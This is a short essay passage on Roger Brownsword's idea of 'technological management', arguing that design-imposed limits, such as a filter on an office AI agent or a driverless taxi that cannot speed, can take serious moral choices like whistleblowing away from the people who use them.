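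The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term *technological management* for controlling behaviour through design instead of rules. One of his concerns is that people who can only do the right thing lose the chance to do it because it is right. How much this matters depends on the choice. Trying to spend more money than an account holds is rarely a matter of conscience, but deciding to report an employer may be one of the most serious moral choices of a person's life.

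A filter on the office agent doesn't have to take such choices away. If the agent can't create public links but its users can, an employee who has decided to publish a document can still do so and take responsibility for it. But if the company makes the agent the only way to reach its files, every limit on the agent also limits the employee. Passengers in a driverless taxi are already limited this way. A human driver with a dying passenger can decide to speed and explain it to the police later, but if the taxi's software makes speeding impossible, nobody in the car can make that decision.
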